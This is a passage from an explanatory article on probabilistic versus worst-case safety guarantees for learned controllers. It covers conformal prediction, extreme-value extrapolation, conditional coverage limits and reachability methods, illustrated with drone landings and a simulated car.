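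u + (σ/ξ)((p/ε)^ξ − 1).

Suppose 100 of 10,000 landings end more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the pad, and σ is 0.1 metres. For ε = 10^-6, the limit is 1.2 metres if ξ is −0.2, 1.7 metres if ξ is close to zero and 3.5 metres if ξ is 0.2. With 100 large scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the data are compatible with all three.

Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the limit. When applied to flood forecasting, this improved on ordinary conformal prediction, whose thresholds were either infinite or too low. However, their guarantee requires the interval to be reliable. If they allot half of a total risk of 10^-6 to the interval, it may be wrong only about once in two million data sets. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic, meaning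 that it holds as the sample size tends to infinity, and only under certain assumptions.

The extrapolation also assumes that the rarest failures continue the pattern of the largest recorded scores. If a motor failure occurs once in 100,000 landings and none of the 10,000 recorded landings includes one, the fitted tail contains no information about it.

### What an average can hide

Two drones that each fail 1 per cent of their landings can differ in where they fail. The first might have a 1 per cent chance of failing from any starting state, while the second always fails from 1 per cent of starting states, such as fast approaches from the left, and never from the others. They have the same V and are equally likely to pass a held-out test, but the second drone will fail every time for a customer whose site requires a fast approach from the left.

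Even a small failure rate can produce many failures over repeated use. Over 1,000 missions, a failure rate of 1 per cent gives ten expected failures, and if the missions are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.996 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the failure rate V must be no more than about one in 100,000. Certifying this with β = 10^-3 takes about 687,000 rollouts without a failure. The confidence parameter β does not grow with the number of missions, because the engineer draws the test data only once, but if the bound is false, it is false for every mission.

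*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using the example of a doctor who predicts how patients will respond to a drug. Predictions that are right for 95 per cent of all patients could be wrong for every patient under 25. Each patient would prefer conditional coverage, which is a 95 per cent probability that the prediction is right for people with exactly their characteristics.

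Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide this for every distribution. For the drone, the reason is as follows:

1. Pick a wind speed, say 6.2 metres per second, and suppose that the drone lands well at that speed.
2. Imagine a second drone that behaves identically except in a tiny band around 6.2, where it lands D metres from the pad.
3. Make the band so narrow that 200 calibration landings will almost certainly miss it. Both drones then produce the same data and receive the same threshold.
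4. To cover the second drone at 6.2 with probability 1 − ε, the threshold must be at least D for almost that share of calibration sets. Since D can be any distance, the average threshold must be infinite.

The same reasoning applies to a failure rate from a held-out test. If only the starting state is random, the drone either always fails from a given state or never does. A conditional guarantee of at least a 95 per cent chance of success from every state then becomes a worst-case guarantee, because the drone can meet it only by never failing.

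A weaker aim is to cover every group that makes up at least a certain share of cases. The engineer can achieve this by lowering the overall risk level. If at most 0.5 per cent of all landings exceed the threshold, at most 5 per cent can exceed it within any group that makes up a tenth of landings, even if all of those landings belong to that group. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better than this when the groups can be arbitrary. For 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up 1 per cent of landings, the engineer therefore needs 99.95 per cent coverage overall and at least 1,999 calibration landings instead of 19.

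### Groups, regions and scaled scores

Coverage within groups is easier to guarantee if the engineer names the groups beforehand. Suppose the team defines ten combinations of wind and approach direction and sets a threshold for each from the landings in that group. For 95 per cent coverage in all ten groups with a total β of 10^-6, it needs at least 315 landings per group, or 3,150 in total, compared with 270 for a single average guarantee. If one group makes up only 1 per cent of normal traffic, waiting for 315 such landings would take about 31,500 flights. The team can shorten this by choosing to fly in those conditions, provided these flights are representative of landings in the group.

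A guarantee for a fixed group is still an average over the states in it, and a state near a boundary may have more in common with the neighbouring group. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider overlapping regions, such as all balls in the state space that contain at least a tenth of the cases. Their method calculates a threshold for each region and gives each state the largest threshold of any region containing it.

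How well this works depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the measure of flexibility used in early sampling theory, which is 7 for balls in a six-dimensional state space. According to the paper's theorem, the thresholds are close to the best possible for this type of method when the dimension is small compared with mn/(ln n)², where n is the number of calibration samples and m is the smallest share that a region may have. With 10,000 samples and m = 0.1, mn/(ln n)² is only about 12, which is not much larger than 7, so the theorem gives little assurance without more data.

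Scaling each score by the usual local error, as with the drone's height above the pad, doesn't require groups, but it still guarantees only the average failure rate. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) is one of a growing number of papers that seek guarantees stronger than an average but weaker than one for each individual case.

### What worst-case methods assume

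Sampling can in principle find the whole reachable set, but the cost grows very quickly. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* considers systems in which nearby states separate at a rate of at most L. To locate every part of the reachable set to within a distance a, the number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to

(R e^(LT)/a)^m,

where R is the radius of the starting region, T is the length of the run and m is now the number of state variables. For six state variables, L = 0.5 per second, a two-second run and an accuracy of one tenth of R, the hardest systems require at least 20 million samples for 99.9 per cent confidence. For a four-second run, they require about 8 billion. A probabilistic bound avoids this growth because it limits only the probability of the region it misses.

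Worst-case methods avoid relying on an average failure rate by assuming more about the system. One approach finds all the linear models that are consistent with the recorded data and a known limit on the noise, then calculates every state that any of those models could reach. Gaussian noise has no such limit. For non-linear systems, the method also needs a Lipschitz constant and a measure of how densely the data cover the state space.

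Huang and colleagues, who calibrated prediction errors so that a change of controller would hardly affect them, compared their method with this approach on the same five-variable linear system. Each method used the same 200 trajectories. The conformal sets again had a target coverage of 95 per cent. The worst-case method also used the true noise limit, which the conformal method did not need.

When the noise was identical in all five variables, the worst-case sets had on average 2.6 times the volume of the conformal ones, and both contained all 10,000 test trajectories. When the noise was independent in each variable, the worst-case sets had 47 million times the volume. Because a volume in five dimensions multiplies five widths, this corresponds to sets about 34 times as wide in each direction, which would still be useless for steering between obstacles.

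Covering every noise sequence accounts for only part of the difference. The calculation also multiplies the current set by the whole range of possible models at each step, so the uncertainty compounds. Increasing the data from 30 to 200 trajectories reduced the final volume by only 1.3 per cent in the first test and 16 per cent in the second.

### Two kinds of guarantee on the same car

Other worst-case methods assume a limit on how fast the model error can change. If the error at a recorded state is 0.2 and can change by at most 0.1 per metre, the error at a state three metres away lies between −0.1 and 0.5. Each recorded state gives such a range, and the true error must lie in all of them.

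Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, show why some limit of this kind is unavoidable. If a planned path enters a region without data, two systems can agree with every recorded observation and still move arbitrarily far apart there, so a reachable set that is certain to contain both paths must be infinitely wide. The argument closely resembles the one against conditional coverage. A finite set is certain to contain the true path only if the engineer bounds the model error where there are no observations.

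Their method, ForeReach, uses a Lipschitz limit on the model error to calculate a reachable set for a fixed plan. It refuses to certify the plan if the set comes too close to an obstacle or leaves the region in which the limit applies. They compared it with several alternatives on a simulated car with six state variables, whose tyres lost grip in hard turns in a way that the model left out. Some plans followed a familiar corridor with many observations, while others turned hard in a direction without any. With 400 observations, averaged over ten repetitions, the results were:

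| Method | Unfamiliar region: sets that contain the true path | Familiar corridor: safe plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% of completed sets | 98.3% |
| Older Lipschitz method | 100% | 0% |
| One calibrated error limit | 4.5% | 98.0% |
| Separate calibrated limit for each region | 90.2% | 7.0% |
| Gaussian process, 2 standard deviations | 1.5% | 100% |
| Gaussian process, 3 standard deviations | 10.2% | 100% |

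In the familiar corridor, the single calibrated limit certified almost as many safe plans as ForeReach. Outside it, the calibrated sets nearly always missed the true path. They contained 42 per cent of the true paths with 25 observations, but fewer as more were added, because the additional observations all came from familiar conditions and so shrank the calibrated limit. This is consistent with conformal theory, which gives no guarantee for plans unlike the calibration data. However, a calibrated limit can badly mislead an engineer who has no warning that a plan has left those conditions.

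ForeReach protected the car in the unfamiliar region by certifying no plans there. For 94.7 per cent of the plans, it stopped before completing a reachable set, and the remaining sets came too close to an obstacle. In another test, with plans from a learned controller, it rejected 5 per cent of the plans closest to the data and 96 per cent of those farthest away. Placing the same 400 observations where the plans went raised the share of safe plans it certified from 69.5 to 97.1 per cent.

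The weak point is the Lipschitz limit. Huang and colleagues derived it from the equations of the simulated car's true error, which a team with a real car would not have. A limit can be too low even if no observation contradicts it. In one test, the true error changed up to 31.7 times as fast as the stated limit allowed, yet every observation was consistent with that limit, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle.

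Gaussian-process bounds have a similar weakness. A Gaussian process predicts the model error and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The bands in the table use two or three standard deviations, so they are not worst-case bounds. Proven versions use a larger multiple and cover all states at once with a chosen confidence. That multiple depends on an assumed limit on how irregular the error function can be, and an engineer who sets the limit too low gets false assurance. The standard calculation also becomes slow with large data sets, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations.

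### When an average is enough

Lindemann and colleagues defend probabilistic bounds on the grounds of feasibility. They argue that checking every possible behaviour becomes too demanding for systems with large learned components, whereas statistical methods can check all but a small fraction. The comparison on the car supports them where deployment resembles the data, since the worst-case method certified hardly any more plans there and needed a limit that few teams could justify. A worst-case requirement can also be impossible to meet, because no drone can withstand a strong enough gust. The engineer then has to exclude some gusts, and deciding which ones are rare enough to ignore requires a judgement about probability.

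As critics say, a low average failure rate does not protect each individual. A guarantee on the average is most suitable when failures do little harm, the same operator bears both the losses and the gains, and no group of users repeatedly faces the bad conditions. For example, suppose a delivery drone misses its landing circle on 1 per cent of attempts and can safely try again. With 1,000 landings a day, the operator can plan for about ten repeats. The same guarantee would be unacceptable if each miss were a crash near people.

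An average guarantee is also a poor basis for treating patients, because one patient's good result does not make up for another's harmful dose. Pasche and colleagues note that regulators often demand very high coverage for floods and financial crises, which may be far more than calibration alone can support with the available data.

Engineers can sometimes guarantee a low failure rate by combining several modest guarantees. Suppose the drone climbs away and hovers whenever its landing controller gets into trouble. If this happens on at most 1 per cent of landings, and the backup fails in at most 1 per cent of those cases, the overall failure rate is at most one in 10,000. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the team needs 368 landings without trouble and 368 successful uses of the backup. Certifying the same rate directly takes about 30,000 landings. But the backup tests must resemble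 the situations in which the landing controller gets into trouble. Those situations are rare, so the team has to create them deliberately. Testing the backup only from a calm hover could miss failures that occur in gusts.

Worst-case reasoning can also provide part of the guarantee, as in barrier-function controllers with a conformal margin. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) similarly combines conformal bounds with safety proofs over a finite horizon. The proof ensures that no dangerous combination of permitted errors is overlooked, but the final guarantee is still probabilistic.
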